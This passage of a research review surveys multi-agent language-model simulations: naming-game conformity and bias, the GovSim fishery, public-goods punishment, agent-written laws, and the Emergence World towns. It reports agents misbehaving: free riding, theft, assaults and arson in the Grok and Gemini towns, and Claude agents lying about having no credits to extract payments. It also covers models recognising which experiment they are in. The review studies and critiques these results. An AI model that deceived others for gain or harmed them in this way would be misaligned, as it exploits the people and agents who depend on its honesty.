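The exact thresholds also depend on how long the experimenters wait. For three of the models Ashery and colleagues tested, the group had to convert within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with agents that remembered three meetings instead of five.

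### When the group gets larger

Flint et al., from the same team, then studied how the group's preference depends on its size. They used pairs of words with social associations, such as "man" and "woman", and four models: GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The words refer to nothing in the game, so a group that settles on "woman" is not expressing an opinion about women.

Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive. Instead, the team used the fact that an agent's choice depends only on its memory. A meeting between two agents with two words has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five meetings can have

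1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memories. The team recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every memory, and then simulated groups by looking up these probabilities. This seems to be a good substitute for live agents. In a check of 64 shorter memories with Phi-4, the looked-up probabilities differed significantly from the model's actual answers in four cases, about as many as chance alone would produce.

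In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways.

- It amplified them. Llama agents that leaned toward "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that chose "Mexican" even more reliably.
- It created them. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It reversed them. Llama agents started with a preference for "straight" over "gay", but their groups settled on "gay".

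The standard theory of the naming game gives each agent a fixed bias and predicts only that the group will amplify that bias. The word that groups converged on also varied by model. Groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the four models' first picks were nearly the same.

Larger groups had stronger preferences. For GPT-4o, the chance of settling on "African" rather than "White" rose as follows.

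| Number of agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The growth isn't proportional to group size and can include a reversal, as when Llama switched from "straight" to "gay" only in groups of six or more. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

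Chance explains much of this pattern. If first picks are like coin tosses, the share choosing one word typically differs from half by about 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. In a small group, the less favoured word can take an early lead by chance, and the other models then quickly copy that word. A large group starts close to an even split, so the models' small but consistent lean can decide the outcome.

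For very large groups, Flint et al. ignore chance altogether and track the share of agents with each possible memory. If x_k is the share with memory k, it changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The sum represents agents arriving at memory k, and −x_k represents those leaving it. The group stops changing when these terms cancel, which nearly always means that every agent remembers only one word.

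For some models and word pairs, only the favoured word is stable. For others, both words are stable, but a group that starts with empty memories always reaches the favoured one. A large group could therefore keep using the other word if something had first led it to adopt that word. The theory also explains two exceptions. Large Llama groups often failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" and between "less" and "more", because neither word in either pair was stable.

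Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regularity that could have turned out differently in a similar group, like driving on the left or the right. Above the threshold, repeated runs always produce the same word, so Anagnou and Salge no longer count it as a norm.

Tests on small groups can mislead people who deploy agents. When groups of ten GPT-4o agents choose between "White" and "African", more than a quarter settle on "White", so the agents would look only moderately biased. A thousand of the same agents would settle on "African" every time. Flint et al. found that bias grew with group size in the same way when agents also exchanged short justifications for their picks. However, all their groups used a single model, and any agent could meet any other.

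### Five meetings instead of the full tally

In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, each agent saw the current opinion of every other agent. An agent in the naming game sees only a small sample. If 60% of the group uses M, there is still about a 32% chance that most of five randomly chosen partners use the other name. Individual agents therefore often misjudge which name is more common, but in a large group many of these errors cancel out.

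A limited memory can also make large groups easier to coordinate, because the prompt stays the same length however many agents there are. In the naming game, 200 Llama 3 agents agreed on a name, while that model's estimated limit with a full tally is about 30 agents. Newer models given a full tally did not weaken in the same way in large groups, so this advantage may matter less now.

Agents in the naming game differ from those given the full tally in more than memory. They also know their own past choices and earn points for matching. No experiment changes these features one at a time, so the better coordination could come from the reward as much as from the memory.

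### Whether the agents are just following instructions

Anagnou and Salge argue that the experimenter gave the agents a motive to match by awarding points for it, and that payoffs like these are already known to produce shared conventions. In their view, the game shows that language models can maintain a norm when they have a reason to, but it does not show which norms they would form without one.

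*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) reports that most of 14 models, when asked about the game's prompt, recognised a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. The groups might therefore be reproducing a result from their training data. The paper also points to a rule in the simulation code that reduces an agent's list of names to the last one that matched, which would make further matches on that name trivial.

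The original team responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They defend the rule as a standard part of the naming game and note that the prompt rewards agreement within a pair but never agreement across the group. When they asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, the models always answered one player. An agent that believed this and repeated its first successful name forever would prevent the group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different names.

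The reply is convincing about recall. A reader couldn't predict from a textbook account of coordination games that M would beat Q, or that Llama 3.1 would abandon Q without any pressure. The complaint about the code also seems less serious because, in the table above, Llama 3.1 usually abandoned a name it had just matched on as soon as a partner used the other one.

Neither name is better than the other, so an agent that adopts its partner's name gives up no judgement and does exactly what its instructions ask. This counts as conformity but not as sycophancy, and it is little evidence of whether the agent would keep a view that it had reasons for. The reward can't explain why the group prefers one name, because it is the same for both names.

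An agent that knew the state of the whole group would earn the most by keeping the settled name until more than half of its possible partners used the other one. Claude and Llama 3 agents gave way to much smaller committed minorities, which looks like too much conformity by that standard. But each agent sees only what appears to be a single partner changing names, so following that partner is sensible. Llama 2 agents conformed too little. Fifteen committed agents were not enough to replace M within the time limit, even though about 65% of the partners that an ordinary agent could meet were using Q.

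*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tests three small models without a reward, which is one way to answer the objection. In each meeting, one agent proposes a word, and the other is shown its own word list and asked whether to add the new word. If it answers yes, the program deletes every other word from both agents' lists, and if it answers no, the program adds the word to the second agent's list. Groups of 150 agents usually agreed on a single word, but Phi-3 14B groups did not agree in the time allowed when the model's output was least random.

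Agreement therefore doesn't require points. But here the program causes much of the agreement. When an agent says yes to adding a word, the program also deletes all the agent's other words, which the agent wasn't asked about. Anagnou and Salge suggest a better comparison, in which the same models do matched tasks with and without a stated payoff, and the difference shows what the models bring from their training.

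## Villages sharing a limited resource

In the naming game, an agent loses nothing by adopting its partner's choice. Sharing a resource is harder, because each agent gains by taking more, but the group suffers if everyone does. Garrett Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons in 1968. Conformity can prevent it if the agents agree on a limit and keep to it.

The best-known test with language models is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all built on the same model, fish a lake for up to 12 months. Each month has three stages.

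1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch. The catches happen at the same time, and then everyone learns who took what.
2. The agents discuss whatever they like.
3. The remaining fish double, up to a cap of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can fish forever. If each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month.

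| Month | Stock at the start | Caught | Left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The decline accelerates because the sustainable catch is half of the current stock. After one month of overfishing, even 10 tons each is too much. With 80 tons in the lake, the agents must cut their catch to 8 tons each to stop the decline, or to 6 tons each to refill the lake in one month.

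### Agreeing on a limit

The original GovSim scores are now out of date, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each with the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river, which all follow the same arithmetic. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never kept a resource going for 12 months. Groups of agents using four of these models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, took all 100 units in the first month of every run. The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus (46.7%), GPT-4 Turbo (40%), Qwen 110B (20%) and GPT-4 (6.7%). Models did better with the lake than with the other two resources.

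Poor foresight probably explains more of these failures than greed. Models that did better on separate questions about sustainable catches also kept their resources going longer, although they may have been more capable in general. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time when they answered such questions alone.

Discussion made up for some of this weakness. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four most successful models, they found 22% more overuse. In most of the conversations they examined, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. The agents rarely enforced it by scolding. Only about 1% of remarks made excuses or threatened punishment, according to an automatic classification that matched a human reader's labels 72% of the time. An agent that had caught too much usually avoided the subject.

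In another test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. It knew nothing of their earlier agreements. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs in 15. Equality fell more clearly, from 94.4 to 71.7 out of 100. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then took less after the others talked to it. Conformity protected that group because the newcomer accepted the others' limit before they copied its catch.

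Telling agents in one sentence that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount also extended survival by four months on average. But this hint gave them the sustainable limit, so they no longer had to work it out. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version of GovSim without discussion, omits the hint for this reason.

### Paying to punish

GovSim agents can complain about an overfisher but can't fine it. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents that power in a public-goods game, where agents pay into a common fund instead of taking from one. Seven agents played 15 rounds without talking to each other. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how much to contribute to its group's fund. Its earnings from this stage were

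20 − own contribution + 1.6 × (group's total contributions) / (number of group members)

If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the contributor and 1.37 to the other six combined. Contributing therefore increases the group's total but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens.

Everyone then received another 20 tokens. In one of the two groups, members could spend these to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave the recipient one token as a reward or took away three as a punishment. If nobody punished, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

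The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in 2006. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Player | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 | Not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
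| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The models without built-in reasoning cooperated well and relied almost entirely on rewards, while people relied more on punishment. The reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less. One o1-mini agent observed that the others had usually given about 10 tokens, and concluded that it would earn the most by giving nothing. Its decision not to conform left the group worse off.

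The results for o3-mini don't quite fit the paper's title. The model's average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the high setting had only one run. Its earnings fell because it also punished more. Each punishment destroys four tokens, including the one the punisher spends, so a group can end up with less than the 40 tokens per member it would have earned by doing nothing.

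### Villages that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used the fishery again to test eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent now needs seven units of fish per round. It can cover a shortfall from savings, but drops out permanently when those run out. The agents can also write laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the village, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round.

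A run counted as a success if the village lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. When the lake could easily feed all five agents, the success rate was 52.5% without laws and 75.0% with them. The evidence for this improvement is weak because the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the study's six comparisons. More than a quarter of the villages without laws either didn't reach the end or had no surviving agents when they did, so the problem was still not trivial for newer models.

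In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Laws hardly helped here, with one success in 40 runs compared with none without laws. Agents often proposed removing members, then voted the proposals down. Across all three versions of the lake, 16.9% of proposals came with a test report that named an agent to be removed, and only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

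Rehm tried three changes to the harshest version.

- Turning on extended reasoning raised the success rate to 27.5%. All 11 successful villages had removed members.
- Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also raised it to 27.5%, but ten of the 11 successful villages kept all five agents.
- Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15.0%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

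Reasoning helped in this fishery but seemed to hurt in the public-goods game. This may be because even a selfish agent has a reason to preserve a lake it needs next month, while a selfish contributor to a common fund loses money on every token it gives unless the others reward or punish it. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

The agents' resistance to removal laws depended on the prompt, so it may not reflect firm independent judgement. Rehm had agents vote on the same law while changing only one note in the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents voted for their own removal 34% of the time without a note, 91% with a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% with a sentence about self-interest.

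Votes also depended on when a removal would take effect. In another set of ballots, a removal law passed 8.3% of the time when the preview named the agent that would be removed immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effect yet. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had understood the law. An agent can apparently reject its peers' proposals and still have no stable view of its own, because its vote depends so much on how the question is presented.

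### Who gets to lead

The experimenter gave the lawmaker in Rehm's third change its power. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for authority that forms without being granted. They based the study on the work of Fei Xiaotong, a Chinese sociologist who described rural society as circles of obligation around each person, strongest for close relatives and weaker further out.

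The simulated village had 18 agents, made up of two families of six and six agents without relatives. They produced three kinds of goods over 30 rounds. In one condition, every agent started with the same skills, and in the other, each group was better at producing a different good. The main runs used DeepSeek-V3, with five runs per condition.

1. The program sorted the agents into communities, mostly by how much they trusted each other on a scale from 1 to 5.
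2. Within each community, agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their working time.
3. Each agent decided on its own work. It did not have to follow any proposal.
4. The program pooled each community's goods and shared them out according to the agents' preferences. The agents then judged each other's behaviour and updated their trust.

Ji and colleagues report that a stable division of labour formed in both conditions, with scores of 0.972 and 0.985 out of 1. These scores are weaker evidence of specialisation than they appear. The paper describes the score in one place as comparing an agent's skills with its preferences, and in another as comparing its skills with its labour. Under either description, an agent with equal skills and equal preferences that split its time equally would get a perfect score without specialising. Agents also became more skilled at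 whatever they worked on, which tends to make their skills match their labour.

The study measures an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final work plans matched its proposals to them. The agents that made the most proposals had by far the most authority. Longer or more complex speeches, accumulated wealth and the agent's trust in its community made little difference once the analysis accounted for proposals. Agents that adjusted their work to suit the community helped the village run smoothly, but they gained no extra authority when all agents had the same skills and only a little when skills differed.

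Part of this result follows from the measure, since an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero. A proposal to grow grain will also look successful if the agent receiving it already intended to grow grain. As with agreement in a vote, showing influence requires knowing what that agent would have done without the proposal.

The designers also set up many of the conditions for the family pattern. When skills were equal, 34.2% of proposals stayed within a family and only 6.9% went from one family to the other. But the program assigned the families, the starting levels of trust and a "kinship protection floor", which presumably kept trust between relatives from falling too far. It used trust to decide which agents could talk to each other. The prompts told agents to let relationships guide their decisions, listed behaviour that should raise or lower trust, and described other agents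 as allies, neutral agents and adversaries. They did not mention Fei's theory or say who should lead.

When Ji and colleagues removed the steps in which agents judged each other and updated their trust, average authority fell by 70% in the DeepSeek runs and proposals between families almost disappeared. The division-of-labour score barely changed. They take this as evidence that the order comes from the social mechanisms rather than from general agreeableness in the models. It also means that the authority depends on steps the designers added. The replication with GPT-4o-mini is hard to rely on because its reported figures for several measures match DeepSeek's to the last digit, which is very unlikely for two different models.

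### Recognising the experiment

The main objection to such simulations is that the agents may be acting out a familiar experiment or following hints in the prompt. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this objection into six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

- Profile: the agents have varied backgrounds.
- Interaction: they respond to one another, not to statistics from the researcher.
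- Memory: they keep and update a lasting internal state.
- Minimal control: the prompt doesn't push them toward the result.
- Unawareness: they can't tell what the experiment is about.
- Realism: researchers who make claims about people compare the results with data from people, not just with a theory.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 42 studies in an early version and 576 studies from 350 papers in the September 2026 version. Only 14 of the 576 met all six requirements. Six recent models correctly identified a study's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases on a smaller sample, so the problem seems to be growing as models improve. The six models also judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered agents too much, although their agreement with human judges was only moderate.

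Games about public goods and shared resources were among the easiest to recognise. In about 90% of those studies, at least half of the models identified the purpose. The figure was 84% for studies of conformity but only about 13% for studies of open-ended societies, such as simulated towns with crime and voting, though there were just ten of those.

Recognising a game when asked about it doesn't prove that an agent acts on that knowledge while playing. Such recognition can't easily explain why so many early GovSim groups emptied the lake in the first month, but it is a more plausible explanation for the reasoning models' free riding. Agents whose cooperation declined cited the Nash equilibrium much more often than agents whose cooperation grew. This is the textbook solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the agents that became less cooperative may have been solving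 a familiar exercise instead of deciding how to treat the other players.

To find out how much these flaws matter, the PIMMUR team repeated five published experiments with redesigned instructions or interactions.

| Experiment | What the original told agents | Original result | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | To favour information that fits their beliefs | 56% believed the news | 33% believed it |
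| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Who was whose friend or enemy | 61% of relationships fitted the theory | 34% fitted it |
| Passing on a message | To repeat it as accurately as possible | The meaning lasted longer | The meaning drifted faster |
| Following the herd | How many peers chose each answer | Agents switched toward their peers | They switched less, and in some versions not at all |
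| Growth of a friendship network | How many friends each agent had | A few agents gathered many friends | The same pattern appeared |

Only the network effect persisted in full. In the friends-and-enemies experiment, the theory predicts patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". Letting the agents talk made almost no difference by itself. The result changed when they also had varied profiles and could no longer tell what the experiment was about, which is good evidence that recognizing the experiment had affected the result.

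The herd result is harder to interpret because the original experiment gave agents an exact count of their peers' answers, while the new version made them infer those answers from a discussion. Agents may have conformed less because the majority was harder to identify. None of the five experiments involved a shared resource, so the re-runs don't show whether GovSim's results would hold under similar changes.

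*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly addresses claims about human society. Someone who wants to know how agents themselves will behave doesn't need them to resemble people. But it is still a problem if the agents recognize the game, because an agent that conserves fish in a well-known game may not conserve a computing budget that nobody has described as a commons.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, are more optimistic about using simulations to study people and consider the remaining challenges tractable. But *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of the field, found that researchers often judge a simulation by whether it looks plausible, or by outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they claim to explain.

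## Four simulated towns, each run by one model

Emergence World, a platform that the New York company Emergence AI introduced in May 2026, simulates a town where ten agents live for 15 days. The agents have homes, money and a town hall, and they can rob and hit one another. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) compared five such towns with identical roles, rules and starting conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5-mini each ran all ten agents in one town, and the fifth town mixed the four models.

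### How the town works

The town has more than 40 locations and follows New York's time and weather. Its agents can read real news and search the internet. At each turn, an agent's prompt describes its role, needs, memories and relationships, and the agent acts by calling one of more than 120 tools. Many tools work only in one place. For example, an agent must be at the town hall to vote and at the police station to file a complaint.

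Each agent has three kinds of memory: a searchable record of dated events, a diary that it writes and rereads, and a file on its relationship with every other agent, including how much it trusts them. An agent can therefore hold a grudge or keep a promise for days, unlike the agents in the naming game, which could remember only five meetings.

Each agent constantly loses energy and dies when it has none left. To recharge, it has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits. It can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserve a grant. It can also ask another agent for credits, or steal them.

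Any agent at the town hall can propose a law. If 70% of all agents support it, an administrator agent puts it into effect. Laws can add an article to the constitution, redistribute credits or permanently remove a resident.

The prompt calls violence criminal and theft illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls arson an extreme criminal act, but nothing enforced these rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that a complaint at the police station had no effect. Emergence AI left out enforcement to find out whether agents would keep shared rules without it.

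### Four outcomes

The crime totals below come from the company's announcement, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Model | Survivors | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
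| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | 183 | A few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 | None | 0 |

Claude's agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a market for credits. They kept passing laws for the rest of the run. The crime count excludes threats, but a separate automatic check of every logged action found no threats in this town and flagged only deception.

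Gemini's agents also survived and wrote laws, and they formed the densest social network, declaring 43 of the 90 possible relationships. Yet they broke the rules throughout the run. Verdict reports 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts, and the remaining 65 crimes were presumably thefts. Akkil and colleagues call the outcome "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", because the agents built elaborate stories together that had no basis in the town's records. This may be a more serious case of conformity than any vote, since the agents seem to have agreed on things that weren't true. However, the researchers chose the label by their own judgment, using a coarse rubric, and we can't tell from it how many agents accepted the stories or whether each would have invented something similar alone.

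In Grok's town, fighting started within hours. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. Just over an hour later, a third agent, Flora, threatened Anchor and stole its credits. Five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day.

GPT-5-mini's agents did very little. They made proposals but never voted on them. As a group, they used only about a fifth of the available tools and declared only one relationship. Emergence AI says they died because they failed to take the actions needed to survive. Their town would have scored almost as well as Claude's on a safety test that counted only crimes.

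### Collapse by violence and by inaction

Grok's and GPT-5-mini's towns thus reached the same outcome in very different ways. Akkil and colleagues somewhat obscure the similarity by labelling Grok's town a collapse but GPT-5-mini's "dysfunction". Their rubric defines collapse as losing more than half of the starting agents before the run ends, which happened in both towns.

But violence doesn't fully explain what happened in Grok's town. Its agents committed 183 crimes in about four days, and Gemini's committed 683 in 15 days. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day, yet none of Gemini's agents died. The rate per living agent must have been higher in Grok's town as its population shrank, but rule-breaking made up a slightly larger share of all actions in Gemini's (5.3% against 4.6%).

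Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who built their own version of the town, concluded from the original logs that the deaths appear to have resulted from lost energy rather than crime. Crime could still have contributed. A thief can take up to ten credits, which the victim may need to recharge, and a burning building keeps everyone out for four hours, including its residents. An agent that uses its turns for revenge also has fewer left for earning. But Gemini's agents faced the same hazards and kept themselves charged. Agents in the two extinct towns probably died of the same immediate cause but differed in what they did instead of looking after themselves.

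It is also unclear how much conformity contributed to the violence in Grok's town. The quoted exchanges look like retaliation, in which an agent responds to whoever attacked it rather than to what most agents are doing. Ten copies of a model that is quick to fight would also produce a violent town even if none imitated another. Separating these explanations would require putting a Grok agent among peaceful neighbours, which the mixed town partly does.

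### What 98% approval measures

The approval rate is the share of agents' votes that favour proposals. Akkil and colleagues call it the "conformity rate" and interpret a rate below 55% as suggesting gridlock, 55% to 85% as healthy, and above 85% as suggesting that the council approves proposals as a formality. They do not derive these cut-offs from anything, and a council that votes only on sensible proposals ought to approve most of them.

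By this standard, Claude's town was far into the unhealthy range. Emergence AI describes a "rubber-stamp dynamic" in which meaningful dissent was largely absent. The paper gives a milder interpretation, that the high number of votes suggests active engagement. A press article by Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, overstates the agreement by reporting 332 votes in favour. That was the total number of votes, of which about 325 were in favour and seven against.

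The voting procedure makes this figure harder to interpret. The proposer counts as a supporter without voting, so a proposal in a town of ten needs six more votes. It passes automatically once it has them, so the other three agents may never vote. The 332 votes come to 5.7 per proposal, which suggests that most laws passed with the minimum. Assuming that the total excludes the proposers' own support, nine agents could have voted on each of the 58 proposals, for a total of 522 possible votes. These break down as follows.

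| | Votes | Share of possible votes |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | About 325 | 62% |
| Against | About 7 | 1% |
| Never cast | 190 | 36% |

Real support was therefore between 62%, if every missing vote would have been against, and 99%, if every one would have been in favour. The lower end is well inside the healthy band.

Closing the vote early could not have hidden much opposition if opponents had been willing to vote. Suppose that one of the nine agents opposes each proposal and that they vote in random order. The opponent is equally likely to vote in any of the nine positions, and in six of them it votes before the sixth supporter. On average, this gives 0.67 votes against for every six in favour, an approval rate of 90%. The rate would be 80% with two opponents and 70% with three. A rate of 98% therefore means that opponents were rare or did not vote.

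There is slight evidence that agents sometimes withheld their votes instead of voting against a proposal. About 325 votes in favour are enough to pass at most 54 of the 58 proposals, so at least four did not pass. A proposal fails once four agents oppose it, so the few votes against can have defeated only one or two. At least two others must have stalled without enough votes, unless the agents that proposed them withdrew them or they were still open when the run ended. The agents in YS's experiment kept private objections to themselves, but their prompt gave them the goal of fitting in. Emergence World's prompt instead includes a warning against voting for everything or simply following others, and its constitution requires agents to use independent judgement.

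### Conformity, similarity or prior agreement

A council can also reach near-unanimity through careful deliberation, when its members settle their differences before the vote. Agents could comment on a draft, its author could revise it, and the administrator agent checked proposals for clarity and duplication. Flora's role included lobbying others face to face. Deliberation is unlikely to explain the agreement on the first day, when ten agents who had never met passed twelve measures, but it could explain the agreement on later days. The released logs record each tool call, so a researcher could count how many proposals changed after an objection.

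Deals for votes don't seem to have mattered. Agents in Grok's town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only one trade there, in which two agents supported each other's proposals. They confirmed none in Claude's town.

Similarity is a more promising explanation. Ten copies of one model read the same constitution and then judged proposals that another copy had written. The constitution already described stagnation as a breach of the social contract and did not recognise claims of progress without evidence. The inaction tax and the testability rule turned these principles into laws, so an agent that accepted the constitution had good reason to support both before hearing from any other agent. A shared tendency to say yes, like the one that prevented De Marzo and colleagues from using "yes" and "no" as neutral options, would raise approval in the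 same way.

Sharing a model isn't enough to explain the agreement among Claude's agents, because Gemini's agents also shared one, read the same constitution and disagreed far more. Something about Claude must have mattered as well. Its agents may have written less divisive proposals, been more inclined to approve whatever they read, or paid more attention to how others had voted, though only the last of these would be conformity.

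Perhaps the agents had no reason to object. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that cooperation and norms are meaningful only where an agent could gain by acting against the group. It holds that language model agents lack this kind of stake and are "disinterested". If that is right, high approval doesn't require social pressure. The inaction tax fits this explanation poorly, because it took credits from some agents, and agents needed credits to stay alive. But a threat to an agent's energy exists only as text in its prompt, and the model may not treat it as a person would treat a threat to their income.

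The best evidence for conformity is that instructions to disagree had little effect. Anchor's role was to challenge the others whenever they agreed too easily, and the constitution explicitly made conformity optional. Yet the town's agents cast only about seven votes against proposals in 15 days. The prompts failed to create an opposition, but Claude may have voted more on the merits of the proposals than on its assigned role.

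Asking each agent alone, as in the earlier example of the tax vote, would help to separate these explanations. One could restore an agent's memory as it was just before a proposal, remove the other agents' votes and comments, and ask it again. One could also ask some copies of the agent to vote on repealing the same law, since an agent that supports both the law and its repeal isn't judging either. The recorded votes aren't enough because they include only seven votes against, too few to show whether agents followed earlier voters.

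Until someone does this, similarity seems the most likely main cause, though silence and revision may also have contributed. The 98% figure is good evidence that open opposition was rare, but almost no evidence of how much the agents influenced one another.

The number of laws also doesn't show whether they worked. Akkil and colleagues note that adding an article doesn't mean that agents obey it. Claude's town had a tax meant to redistribute credits, but its wealth still ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.48, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one agent has everything). The researchers' benchmark for a well-functioning economy is below 0.40. Gemini's agents, who added far fewer articles, ended at 0.51.

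### False pleas of poverty

Claude's agents committed no crimes, but they told more confirmed lies than the agents in any other town. To find misconduct in ordinary speech, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the records of credits, votes and actions.

| Model | Flags | Verified deception | Declared experiments | False alarms | Impossible to check |
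|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All 18 verified cases in Claude's town were false pleas of poverty. An agent would tell one neighbour after another that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had credits. The prompt stated each agent's own balance at every turn, so the liars had the correct figure. It also gave a rough bracket for every other resident's wealth, which should have made the targets suspicious. An agent that paid despite this evidence would have been sycophantic in the sense used here, and such payments could be counted from the ledger.

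The 11 experiments were in effect conformity experiments that the agents ran on one another. The agents agreed in advance to publish claims they knew to be false and then measure how the town responded. Laws that rewarded testable claims encouraged this, as did the agents' roles, one of which involved setting up trust tests. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether such a lie counts as a violation.

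The figures overstate how common the lies were, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five, and all 29 flags came from about six episodes. The ranking of the towns is also weakly supported. Claude's agents had 18 cases in 15 days, or 1.2 a day, and Grok's had four in about four days, which is nearly the same rate. In Gemini's town, half of the flags could not be checked, and the flagging model belongs to the same family as the agents, so it may have missed more lies there than in the other towns.

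A false statement isn't necessarily an attempt to deceive, either. One agent in Grok's town announced that it was dying and begged for one more credit while it held about 15. It never recharged, so it had no apparent use for another credit, and it may just have lost track of how recharging worked.

It is unclear whether lying was against the rules. The paper lists deception among the things agents were explicitly told not to do, but elsewhere defines these cases as actions that break no explicit rule. The prompts and constitution in its appendix forbid violence, theft and arson but don't mention lying. Claude's agents may therefore have followed written rules very well but behaved less well where no rule applied.

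That would be worth knowing before trusting them with money. A short test would have missed it, because all 29 flags came after the first nine days, when the town looked flawless on both crime and honesty. Agents that invent a shortage to get credits are acting as if they have something to gain at the others' expense, so a lack of competing interests can't be the only reason they almost never voted against one another's laws.

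### How far the results carry

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report one run of each, which they consider representative. They say the broad outcome was the same every time but the numbers varied. So it is plausible that Claude's towns were generally peaceful and Grok's generally weren't. But readers can't tell whether approval in Claude's town was always near 98% or sometimes 80%, or whether agents falsely claimed to be poor in every run.

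The researchers chose fast, cheap models because ten agents with 120 tools are expensive to run for two weeks. Newer models have since superseded all four. The comparison was also uneven because the Grok version used had no built-in reasoning. In the Asch-style experiments, reasoning before answering halved conformity, and it might well affect whether an agent retaliates or goes home to recharge.

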